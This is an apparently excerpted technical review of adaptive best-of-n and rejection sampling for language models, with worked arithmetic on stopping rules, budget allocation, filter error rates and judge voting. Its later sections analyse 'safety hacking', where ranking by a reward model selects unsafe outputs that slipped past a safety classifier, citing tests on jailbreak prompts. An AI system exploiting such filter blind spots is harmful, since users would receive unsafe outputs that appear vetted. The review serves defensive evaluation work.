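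These savings apply to finding answers with high reward scores. The tests used the same reward model to guide the stopping and to score the results, so they don't show that people would find the answers equally good. *BEACON* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same stopping problem and also avoids training an additional model.

### Drawing in two batches

Sequential drawing makes the wait longer, averaging 50 seconds in the uniform example at 10 seconds per candidate. Jacobson and colleagues argue that halving a request's compute is rarely worth doubling its waiting time in live serving, and they allow at most two batches.

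The system draws the first batch in parallel and scores it. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, written as a number between 0 and 1, the expected improvement from N more draws is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

In the uniform example, suppose both batches contain four candidates, so the second costs 0.08. If the best score in the first batch is 0.6, the expected improvement from the second is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6^5/5 = 0.216, and the second batch is worth drawing. If the best score is 0.8, the expected improvement is 0.8^5/5 = 0.066, and the system should stop. The break-even score is 0.776, and all four candidates in the first batch score below that with probability 0.776^4 = 36%.

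| Rule (illustration) | Mean draws | Mean score | Net value | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.737 | 10 s |
| Up to two batches of four | 5.5 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 14 s |
| One at a time | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 50 s |

The two-batch rule captures 44% of what one-at-a-time stopping gains over best-of-6, and adds less than 4 seconds to the average wait.

The ranking changes if waiting time also reduces net value. Suppose each second subtracts 0.005, a quarter of what each draw subtracts, and the adaptive rules adjust their thresholds to account for this. The net values are then 0.687 for best-of-6, 0.700 for two batches and 0.626 for drawing one at a time. Two batches are now the best choice, but only slightly better than a fixed n.

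Jacobson and colleagues also use how long the first batch took. A slow first batch often means a busy server or a prompt with long answers, so the second batch will probably be slow too. In the illustration, the break-even score is 0.70 if the first batch took 10 seconds and 0.64 if it took 20. The system is therefore less likely to draw more candidates when they would take longest, and it doesn't need to monitor the server's load directly.

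They simulated the method with four generators, three reward models and prompts from the same two datasets, allowing any batch size up to 320. Counting only draws, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer. If the system had known each prompt's score distribution exactly, it would have saved 25.0%, and deciding after each draw whether to stop would have saved 48.75% with the same knowledge. The two-batch rule therefore loses more than half of its potential saving because the system has to estimate the distribution from the first batch.

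When the simulations also counted waiting time, the result depended on how the server behaved. They treated each second of waiting as equivalent to drawing 10 or 100 candidates.

| How a batch's time depends on its size | Price of a second | Saving, ignoring measured time | Saving, using measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 candidates | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Partly | 10 candidates | −0.5% | 2.6% |
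| In full proportion | 10 candidates | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| In full proportion | 100 candidates | 9.9% | 28.2% |

If a server has enough spare capacity to generate the whole batch in parallel, the operator may as well use a fixed n. Adaptive batches are most useful on a full server that must generate the candidates one after another. These figures assume that the first batch's time predicts the second's almost perfectly, and nobody has yet tested the method on a live server. Jacobson and colleagues also point out that the method gives users different amounts of compute depending on when their requests arrive, which may matter to operators who want to treat users equally.

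### Dividing a budget among prompts

When a batch of prompts shares a fixed total number of draws, an extra draw on one prompt means one fewer on another, so the operator has to compare how much each prompt would gain from one more.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts and 50 draws. A draw is acceptable with probability 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.05 on the hard one. If each prompt gets 25 draws, the easy one is almost certain to succeed and the hard one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^25 = 0.72, so the expected number of successes is 1.72. A two-stage method instead draws 10 for each prompt, then gives the remaining 30 to whichever has failed so far. The hard prompt then gets up to 40 draws and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87, which raises the expected number of successes to 1.87. The advantage shrinks with a larger budget. With 100 draws,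 an even split gives 1.92 expected successes, and the two-stage method, still starting with 10 draws per prompt, gives 1.99.

AdaBoN extends this to numerical scores:

1. The system draws the same number of candidates for every prompt and scores them.
2. For each prompt, it turns the observed scores into a smooth estimate of the score distribution.
3. It samples from this estimate, without calling the generator, to predict how much the best score would rise with one more draw, two more, and so on.
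4. It assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted gain.
5. It generates all the assigned candidates in parallel and releases the best one for each prompt.

Assigning draws one at a time gives the best total if the estimates are right, because each additional draw on a prompt adds less than the one before. The system calls the generator in only two rounds, which limits the added wait. The calculation between rounds took about 0.08 seconds.

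In Raman and colleagues' main tests, the exploratory sample used 75% of the budget, although they describe it as small. Each batch had five prompts and 600 draws. Every prompt got 90 draws, and the remaining 150 went to the prompts with the largest expected gain. They tested 12 pairs of generator and reward model on 50 batches from AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, and compared the sum of the best scores with the sum from an even split. The median win rate ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across the pairs, where 0.50 means no advantage.

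They also report that AdaBoN was competitive with even splits of about 150 draws per prompt, over 20% more than its own 120. This measure overstates the advantage because it also counts lucky wins against larger budgets. The best of 120 fresh draws on a single prompt beats the best of N others with probability 120/(120 + N). The measure adds up the win probabilities for every N from 1 to 240, so an even split of 120 would itself score over 130. The real advantage is therefore probably well below 20%.

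A simpler baseline shows that predicting the gain matters. It used the same exploratory draws but assigned the rest in proportion to how much each prompt's scores varied. It did no better than an even split, with a median win rate of 0.48 to 0.50 against it. A wide spread of scores doesn't by itself mean that another draw will beat the best of 90.

AdaBoN did worst with a Qwen generator and the ArmoRM reward model. Its median win rate was 0.54 on AlpacaEval and 0.49 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it beat the even split in only 38% of batches. Raman and colleagues explain that this pair's scores usually bunch near the top, with a long tail of low ones, so the best of 90 draws is already close to the best possible and more draws would add little on any prompt.

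Another problem is that AdaBoN's objective adds up raw scores across prompts, although reward scales vary by prompt. It can therefore draw more candidates for a prompt because that prompt's scores span a wide range, even if people would see little difference between the answers.

AdaBoN improves with batch size. For one pair, going from 3 prompts to 20 raised the average win rate by as much as 0.15. With a single prompt, it cannot shift candidates between prompts, and Jacobson and colleagues note that it then generates as many candidates as best-of-n and takes twice as long. It suits an overnight job or a queue of requests better than a live chat.

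### Setting n before drawing

An operator could avoid exploratory draws by using the prompt to predict how many candidates to draw. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) does this with hand-written rules. The system rates a prompt on features such as its length, its math symbols and the number of reasoning steps it seems to need. The full version also has the model write a short draft and measures the model's confidence in it. Fuzzy logic, which lets a prompt count as partly medium and partly hard, combines the ratings into a number of candidates between 1 and 8. The operator can look up which rules produced each number.

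The main tests left out the draft and compared the method with always drawing 8 candidates, using two small generators, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The system chose among the answers without a reward model, by combining a form of voting with the generator's confidence. On MATH, the method drew 10.8% fewer candidates with Phi and 14.5% fewer with Qwen, and Qwen's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it drew only 1.4% and 3.9% fewer, and Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.4%. These changes in accuracy are within the margin of error.

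It is doubtful that the adaptive method beats a simple baseline. It was clearly more accurate than a fixed n of 1, 2 or 3, but it also drew far more candidates. The natural comparison is a fixed n of 7, which draws 12.5% fewer candidates than a fixed n of 8 and needs no rules, but Kashaniyan and Jannesari don't report it. Their other results allow a rough estimate. With Phi on MATH, a fixed n of 5 reached 54.3% and a fixed n of 8 reached 57.4%. Linear interpolation gives about 56.4% at 7.07 draws, the adaptive method's average, compared with its actual score of 57.0%. The margin of error for each result is nearly 3 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that the rules identify which prompts need fewer candidates.

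Removing individual signals also had mixed effects. Without the language-analysis features, the method drew 6.90 candidates on GSM8K instead of 7.86, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 80.7%. Prompt signals may work better when a model learns them from past results, but an operator should first check that they do better than spreading the same total number of draws evenly across prompts.

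### When to give up

With a pass/fail filter, the system still needs a cap on draws in case no candidate passes. The value of an answer can determine this cap. If V is how much better an acceptable answer is than abstaining, another draw is worthwhile when the probability that it passes, multiplied by V, exceeds its cost.

For example, under the earlier beta distribution with a = 0.35 and a second parameter of 2, the next draw after k failures passes with probability 0.35/(2.35 + k). If V is $0.50 and a draw costs $0.0113, the fourteenth draw is just worth making because its expected value is 0.35/15.35 × $0.50 = $0.0114, but the fifteenth is not because its expected value is 0.35/16.35 × $0.50 = $0.0107. The best rule is therefore a fixed cap of 14 draws, which leaves 46% of prompts unanswered. If V were $5, the cap would be 153, and 21% would go unanswered.

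A fixed cap is the best rule here because the only information available about a prompt is the number of failed draws. If the operator can estimate a prompt's acceptance rate s in advance, from similar past traffic or a trained predictor, the cap can depend on that estimate. Setting caps to reach the same reliability on every prompt can work very badly, because the prompts with the lowest acceptance rates then use most of the budget.

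Comparing value with cost gives the opposite result. With V = $0.50, a draw is worth its cost only if s exceeds 0.0113/0.50 = 2.3%. The system should keep drawing at s = 0.1 and shouldn't start at s = 0.001.

The same holds when the operator divides a fixed budget in advance. After m draws, one more raises the chance of at least one pass by (1 − s)^m × s. As *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes, this gain is largest when s = 1/(m + 1), so the budget should go to prompts of intermediate difficulty. A tenth draw adds 3.9 percentage points at s = 0.1, but only about 0.1 points at s = 0.5 or s = 0.001. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) applies this by sorting prompts into three groups by predicted difficulty and giving fewer draws to easy prompts and probably unsolvable ones. Bae (2026), in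 *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, links the peak at intermediate difficulty to pass/fail goals. With numerical scores, the operator has to estimate the gain from the scores themselves, as AdaBoN does.

Some prompts will still reach a cap chosen this way. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) reports how often this happened in a related task, choosing worked examples for a prompt. The system sampled random sets of examples, tested each with a predictor, and used a fallback if none passed within a cap based on the query's predicted difficulty. Queries in the easier groups often needed only one or two attempts. In the hardest group, 14.3% of queries reached the cap in one test with a Llama model and 28.6% in another with a Qwen model.

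The best cap also depends on what the system does after it gives up. Suppose the operator can hand the prompt to a stronger model that nearly always gives an acceptable answer for $0.20. A passing candidate then saves only $0.20, and the cap in the beta example falls from 14 to 4. On a harmful request, the operator may want a refusal, in which case V is close to zero and the system should abstain after very few failures. Estimates of s and V can be wrong, so a hard limit is useful in any case. A cap of 14 limits the cost of any one request to $0.0305 + 13 × $0.0113 = $0.18.

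### When the score is misleading

All these rules treat a high score as a sign of a good answer. If the score is unreliable, extra draws can make the released answer worse. In one of Kashaniyan and Jannesari's baselines, Phi-3-mini got 45.1% of MATH problems right with one candidate and 26.1% with best-of-5. Choosing among the five at random would have kept accuracy at about 45%, so the selection rule must have favored wrong answers. In another test, with a cap of 32 candidates, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced at least one right answer on 88.7% of GSM8K problems, but the system released a right answer on only 64.5%. On most of the problems it got wrong, the system had already drawn a right answer, so better selection could have fixed the error without more draws.

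Percentile-based rules have another weakness as safety measures. Kalayci and colleagues compare each candidate with the best the generator can do on the same prompt, and Jacobson and colleagues compare it with the generator's other answers. If all the candidates are harmful, these rules can therefore release the least bad one, as best-of-n can, and they may even stop early because that candidate ranks near the top.

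Percentile rules need the same final safety check as speculative rejection, with the option to abstain. Because the safety classifier can be wrong, the operator should also have people rate a sample of released answers at several values of n. The cap on n should be no higher than the value at which their ratings stop improving.

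## What filter errors do when acceptable outputs are rare

Real filters reject some acceptable outputs and pass some unacceptable ones, so the acceptance rate s no longer equals p, the share of acceptable outputs among draws. These errors make little difference on easy prompts, but on hard prompts, where acceptable outputs are rare, most of the outputs that pass may be unacceptable.

### How precision depends on the prompt

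A draw can pass because it is acceptable and the filter rightly accepts it, which has probability tp. It can also pass because it is unacceptable and the filter wrongly accepts it, which has probability f(1 − p). The acceptance rate is therefore

s = tp + f(1 − p)

and the precision of accepted outputs is tp/s.

As an illustration, suppose the filter passes 95% of acceptable outputs and 2% of unacceptable ones, so t = 0.95 and f = 0.02.

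- At p = 0.5, s = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.485. The system needs 1/0.485 = 2.1 draws on average, and 0.475/0.485 = 98% of accepted outputs are acceptable.
- At p = 0.01, s = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0293. The system needs 34 draws on average, and 0.0095/0.0293 = 32% of accepted outputs are acceptable.

At p = 0.01, the generator produces on average 99 unacceptable outputs for each acceptable one. A filter that passes 2% of unacceptable outputs and 95% of acceptable ones therefore passes about twice as many unacceptable outputs as acceptable ones.

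| Acceptable share p | Mean draws, error-free filter | Mean draws, this filter | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.8 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 34 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 48 | 4.5% |

The filter is therefore least reliable on the prompts that need the most draws. Its errors also make hard prompts appear to need fewer draws than they do. The acceptance rate can't fall below f, so this filter never needs more than 1/0.02 = 50 draws on average, even if the generator can't write an acceptable output at all. The mean is no longer infinite for such prompts, as it was earlier, but only because the filter eventually accepts a bad output.

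Counting passes in a pilot doesn't show how many outputs are acceptable. A filter could pass about 2% of outputs whether one in a thousand is acceptable or none are. To find out, people have to check a sample of the outputs that passed, including some from hard prompts.

To keep precision at 98% when p = 0.01, the operator would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.0002, a hundred times lower. Raising the threshold lowers f but usually lowers t as well. If a stricter threshold gives t = 0.5 and f = 0.001, then s = 0.005 + 0.00099 ≈ 0.006. Precision rises from 32% to 83%, but the mean number of draws rises about fivefold, from 34 to 167.

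Testing the filter on one draw per prompt can understate the share of unacceptable answers a system will return if it keeps drawing until an output passes. Suppose 90% of prompts have p = 0.5 and the other 10% are hard prompts with p = 0.01. With one draw each, only 2.5% of accepted outputs are unacceptable, because few outputs from the hard prompts pass. If the system keeps drawing until something passes, every hard prompt gets an answer, and the unacceptable share rises to 0.9 × 2.06% + 0.1 × 67.6% = 8.6%. That is more than three times the share in the test, and nearly four-fifths of the unacceptable answers come from the hard prompts.

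### A ceiling on success

Iyengar derives the probability that the system releases an acceptable output when it draws n candidates and chooses at random among those that pass:

success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^n is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and tp/s is the chance that the chosen candidate is acceptable. Threshold rejection sampling with a cap of n has the same success rate, because the first candidate to pass is as likely to be acceptable as any other that passes. As n grows, the success rate approaches tp/s but can't exceed it.

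The following illustration uses the filter above on a prompt with p = 0.01.

| Cap n | Acceptable output released | Unacceptable output released | Nothing released | Success with an error-free filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 17.4% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 64.1% | 5.1% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The filter's errors lower success only slightly with 10 draws, from 9.6% to 8.3%, but halve it with 100. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 draws reduces abstentions by 69 percentage points, but two-thirds of the additional releases are unacceptable. The success rate doesn't show this because abstentions and bad releases both count as failures. Treating them alike is reasonable for exam questions, but a safety operator would much prefer an abstention to a bad release.

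The ceiling also affects which curve to use when forecasting from a pilot. For an error-free filter, a power law predicted success slightly better than Iyengar's fitted formula. When he simulated a filter with false acceptances on MATH and CodeContests, the power law was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points at up to 8,192 draws, because it kept predicting growth after success had leveled off. His formula was off by 1.9 points. With the real public tests on CodeContests as the filter, the power law was off by 2.8 points and his formula by 2.1. The formula assumes that candidates for the same prompt are independent, so it may do worse if the generator keeps producing near-copies of the same wrong answer.

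False rejections matter most when there are few draws. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar filtered patches by a language model's estimated probability that each was correct. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the system had no other attempt. His proposed planning method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. These choices also assume that abstaining is no better than giving a wrong answer.

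### When more judges lower precision

An operator can try to reduce errors by having several judges (language models prompted to evaluate an answer) vote on each candidate. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of three in the illustration with p = 0.01 would pass an acceptable output with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.0012. Precision would rise from 32% to 89%.

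In practice, a wrong answer that fools one judge often fools the others. For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio f/t:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t))

Iyengar points out that a majority vote therefore lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the false acceptance rate, f, by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate, t. An increase in f is not enough by itself, since t may increase by a larger factor.

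In one of his examples, p = 0.4 and 60% of the wrong answers are convincing. Each judge passes a convincing wrong answer with probability 0.75 and any other wrong answer with probability 0.05, so a single judge has f = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47. A majority of many judges almost always passes the convincing wrong answers and rejects the others, so f rises to 0.6. If every judge passes the same 90% of right answers, t stays at 0.9 and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each right answer instead convinces 60% of judges, the majority vote raises t from 0.6 to 1, and precision rises from 46% to 53% despite the higher f.

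Iyengar found both patterns in data from eight language-model judges that each rated answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. He compared a single call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls.

| Measured result | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false acceptance rate | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in true acceptance rate | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
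| Problems where precision fell or rose | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Change in success with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

A single call to a math judge passed 51% of wrong answers. A third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly preserved their shared mistakes. The additional calls did slight harm and brought no benefit.

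Even where voting helps, the compute it uses matters. Iyengar counted each judge call as equal to a new candidate and measured how far fixed rules fell short of the best allocation in hindsight. On the science questions, always using nine calls lost 3.8 percentage points and always using one lost 2.6, so the best number was usually in between. On MATH-500, always using one call was nearly optimal, losing 0.1 points.

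The operator can't reliably use the judges' average error rates to predict the benefit, because error rates vary with the difficulty of the problem. For the science questions with 64 candidates, the prediction based on average rates was a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls. The prediction based on each pilot problem's own rates was 4.6 points, and the actual gain was 4.8.

### When a false acceptance has a cost

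*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early demonstration of these limits on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests were the filter, and much larger test suites were the standard for correctness. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often.

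Resampling can't improve this share, because it only produces more solutions of the same kind. If a weak model's passing solutions are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't match the strong one by resampling. This was true of several tested models when compared with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Most of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor.

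The false acceptance rate f can be higher for a stronger model. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's accepted solutions can still be correct more often, because it writes far fewer wrong solutions. For illustration, suppose the filter accepts every correct solution (t = 1). A weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 then has a precision of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0135) = 88%, while a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a precision of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.031) = 97%.

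An operator who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure the filter's error rates again. Adjusting the threshold may be enough if the filter is a reward model, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong math answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so.

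Stroebl and colleagues also measured what happens when a false acceptance does harm, for example by putting a subtle bug into a product. They gave each correct solution a value of 1, each abstention a value of 0, and each false acceptance a penalty between 0 and 8, with no penalty for computation. At a penalty of 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main test. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

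The best cap is small because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, and on hard problems more of the passing solutions are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of problems, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of attempts on easy problems, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% on the rest. The tests pass every right solution and 25% of wrong ones. Working through these numbers gives:

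| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the problem is hard | Share of passing solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a false acceptance does C times as much harm as a correct solution does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if the precision of its passes is above C/(1 + C). At C = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the system should make two attempts. At C = 4, it is 80%, so the system should make one. At C = 10, it is 91%, so the system should make none. If a harmful output is 99 times as bad as a useful answer is good, precision must be above 99%.

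This changes the earlier rule for giving up, which weighed the value of an answer only against the cost of a draw. Let V be the value of an acceptable answer over abstaining, and L the loss from an unacceptable one. A draw is worth making if V × tp − L × f(1 − p) exceeds its cost. In the example with p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, this expression is negative whenever L is more than about half of V, so cheaper computation can't make the draw worthwhile in that case.

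These results date from 2024 and cover simple coding problems, and the best cap varied considerably. For the Code Llama models, the share of false passes rose more slowly with each attempt, so their best caps were much higher when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Best-of-n and the highest scores

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random one that passes, so its success depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar proves that as n grows, its success rate approaches the precision at the top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the average precision above a threshold.

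Suppose 1% of draws get a very high score, but only 40% of these are acceptable because a flaw in the reward model gives some bad outputs very high scores. Another 9% get a high score, and 90% of these are acceptable. The remaining 90% get low scores, and none are acceptable. A threshold that accepts the top two groups has a precision of (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.9)/0.1 = 85%.

| Number of candidates n (illustration) | Success of best-of-n | Success of a threshold with a cap of n |
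|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 55% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% |
| 100 | 58% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 85% |

The success rate of best-of-n rises until n is about 31, when 27% of batches contain a very high score, and then falls. At n = 100, the chance that a batch contains at least one very high score is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%. Best-of-n succeeds in 40% of those batches and 90% of the others, so its overall success rate is 0.63 × 0.4 + 0.37 × 0.9 = 58%.

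Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak judges and reward models. On MATH-500, releasing the highest-scoring candidate was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. But on the graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call per candidate. Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy at the top of the score range, so an operator has to test that range directly.

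### Raising the threshold as n grows

A typical reward model has no natural threshold for acceptable answers, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) creates a threshold by letting the people who compare answers reject all of them. The reward model is trained on these choices so that a person is equally likely to choose or reject an answer that scores zero, and answers that score above zero count as acceptable.

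A fixed threshold of zero becomes less reliable as n grows. In one test, standard best-of-n released 104 unacceptable outputs with scores above zero at n = 1 and 210 at n = 32, although the average quality of its outputs improved. On a hard prompt, each additional bad candidate adds another chance that the reward model will mistakenly score one above zero.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold with the number of candidates. They collect the scores of many candidates on hard prompts and let F(x) be the share that score at or below x. For N candidates, they choose the threshold τ so that

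F(τ)^N = F(0)

The chance that the best of N candidates scores at or below τ then equals the chance that a single candidate scores at or below zero. If 95% of candidates on hard prompts score below zero, the chance that all 32 do is 0.95^32 = 19%, so at a threshold of zero, at least one passes 81% of the time. Reducing this to 5% requires a threshold at the 99.84th percentile, since 0.95^(1/32) = 0.9984. In Rho and Lee's test, the thresholds rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32.

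The system draws candidates in small batches and stops as soon as the best so far exceeds the current threshold. If no candidate has exceeded it by the end, the system can abstain. Rho and Lee compared two settings, each using up to two batches of 16, with standard best-of-32.

| Measured result | Best-of-32 | Rising thresholds | Fixed threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
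| Acceptable outputs rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Precision | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |

Rising thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, but the system rejected 44% of cases, compared with 13% for best-of-32. Most of the additional outputs it rejected were acceptable. The best-of-32 baseline apparently used the same reward model with a threshold of zero, so the improvement comes from the higher thresholds, not the new training data.

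The fixed threshold of zero reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or 23%, by skipping the second batch when the first contained an output that passed. It accepted slightly more bad outputs than best-of-32, so it suits tasks where speed matters and a poor answer does little harm.

The evidence is limited to a small test in which a 270-million-parameter generator had to complete movie reviews so that they were positive. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, made the training choices and judged the results. Rho and Lee describe a test with 1,000 prompts, but the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000. They also identified the hard prompts with the reward model they were calibrating, so the calibration would have missed any prompts on which that model overrated most answers. The arithmetic behind rising thresholds applies more widely, but this test does not justify expecting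 the same 70% reduction from a safety classifier.

### Safety hacking

Many systems use a safety classifier to remove harmful candidates and a reward model to choose the best of those that remain. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how errors in the two models can combine. The classifier wrongly passes a few unsafe outputs, and if the reward model gives these high scores, best-of-n selects them more often as n grows. They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the released output passes the safety filter but is unsafe, which can happen without an attacker.

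For a score level x, let A(x) be the share of all draws that are safe, pass the filter and score above x, and let B(x) be the same share for unsafe outputs. Among n draws, the expected numbers of these safe and unsafe candidates are n × A(x) and n × B(x). If we can choose x for each n so that, as n grows, n × A(x) shrinks toward zero while n × B(x) grows without limit, the chance of releasing an unsafe output approaches 100%.

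An extreme example is a prompt on which 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. Best-of-n releases an unsafe output whenever it draws at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% at n = 100 and 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99% at n = 500. Even if they were only 0.1% of draws, the probability would reach 95% at about 3,000 candidates. Wachi and colleagues prove that the average errors of both the safety classifier and the reward model can be arbitrarily small in such a case, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out safety hacking.

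Best-of-n can favor unsafe outputs even when they score lower on average. In a simulation, 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. Safe outputs had an average score of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the unsafe scores varied five times as much. Among runs in which something passed, best-of-n released an unsafe output 2.3% of the time at n = 1 and 99.96% of the time at n = 8,192. Choosing randomly among the passing candidates kept the rate near its original level.

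### Why a low acceptance rate makes the guarantee weaker

Wachi and colleagues also bound the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass, before any ranking. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the safety classifier's score, where a safe output should get 1 and an unsafe one 0, and let b be the threshold. The unsafe share is then at most

e² / (b² × s)

An unsafe output that passes should have scored 0 but scored at least b, so its squared error is at least b². Such outputs can therefore make up at most e²/b² of all draws and, with an acceptance rate of s, at most e²/(b²s) of accepted outputs.

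For example, if e = 0.1 and b = 0.95, the bound is 2.2% at s = 0.5, 11% at s = 0.1 and 55% at s = 0.02. At s = 0.01 it exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the share. The actual share may be much lower than the bound, but an operator can't establish this from the average error alone.

### Results with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested safety hacking on 714 harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. They drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B at a threshold of 0.95. They treated the judgments of a separate classifier, released with the HarmBench set of harmful requests, as correct, so that classifier's errors affect the results.

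With Beaver, a reward model trained on human preferences, the unsafe share of released answers rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. These percentages exclude cases where nothing passed. As n grew, Beaver's scores for the released answers rose, but GPT-5-mini rated the answers lower on a scale that penalized unsafe and unhelpful text.

The system can select an unsafe answer because no safe answer passed the filter, or because the unsafe answer outscored every safe one that passed. At n = 256, no safe answer passed in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe answer passed but Beaver scored an unsafe one higher. Drawing more samples made the first failure less common, so the increase in unsafe selections came entirely from the ranking.

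Replacing the reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2 reversed the trend. With the same answers and safety filter, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% at n = 1 to 6.8% at n = 256. An unsafe answer outscored a safe one in 5.3% of cases, less than half of Beaver's rate. An operator who evaluates only the safety classifier would miss this difference. The trend may not continue beyond 256 candidates, where the selected answers have even higher scores.

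The increase with Beaver, from 9.1% to 13.4%, is far smaller than in the simulation. It matters for a safety measure, but it doesn't suggest that most outputs would be unsafe at practical values of n. The same test with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, showed the same pattern with a smaller increase.

### Limiting how strongly the ranking favors one candidate

The ranking can't magnify the filter's errors very much if no candidate gets too large a share of the probability. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which chooses at random among the passing candidates but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. It first clips the reward scores to a fixed range. Each candidate's weight is then

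max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is its clipped score, β controls how strongly the scores count, and λ is the number that makes the average weight 1. A weight of 2 means that the system is twice as likely to release the candidate as it would be with an even choice.

Suppose three candidates pass with scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system releases the top candidate two-thirds of the time and the middle one a third. At β = 4, λ is −3 and the weights are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so the probabilities are 25%, 33% and 42%. Best-of-n would always release the top candidate.

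If R is the width of the clipped score range, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β, whatever the number of candidates n. With R = β, the largest possible weight is 2, so if 1% of passing outputs are unsafe, the system releases an unsafe one at most 2% of the time. Wachi and colleagues state a looser bound, about 11% in this case, but it covers any method that limits concentration in a similar way.

The drawback of pessimistic sampling is that it often passes over the best-scoring answer. When the reward model ranks safe answers above unsafe ones, this also reduces safety. At n = 256 with Skywork, pessimistic sampling released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. With Beaver, its unsafe rate stayed closer than that of best-of-n to the rate for random choice. An operator should therefore measure whether the reward model favors safe or unsafe answers before choosing between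 the two methods.

The theory covers systems that draw independent candidates, filter them once and rank them. It doesn't cover tree search or repeated revision, where scores from earlier steps influence what the generator writes next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that these methods could magnify filter errors more, but they haven't measured this.

Limiting concentration also can't remove unsafe outputs that the filter has passed. In the illustration with p = 0.01, 68% of accepted outputs are unacceptable, so even a random choice among them releases an unacceptable one 68% of the time. To lower that rate, the operator needs a filter with fewer false acceptances, a generator that produces acceptable outputs more often, or a rule for abstaining.

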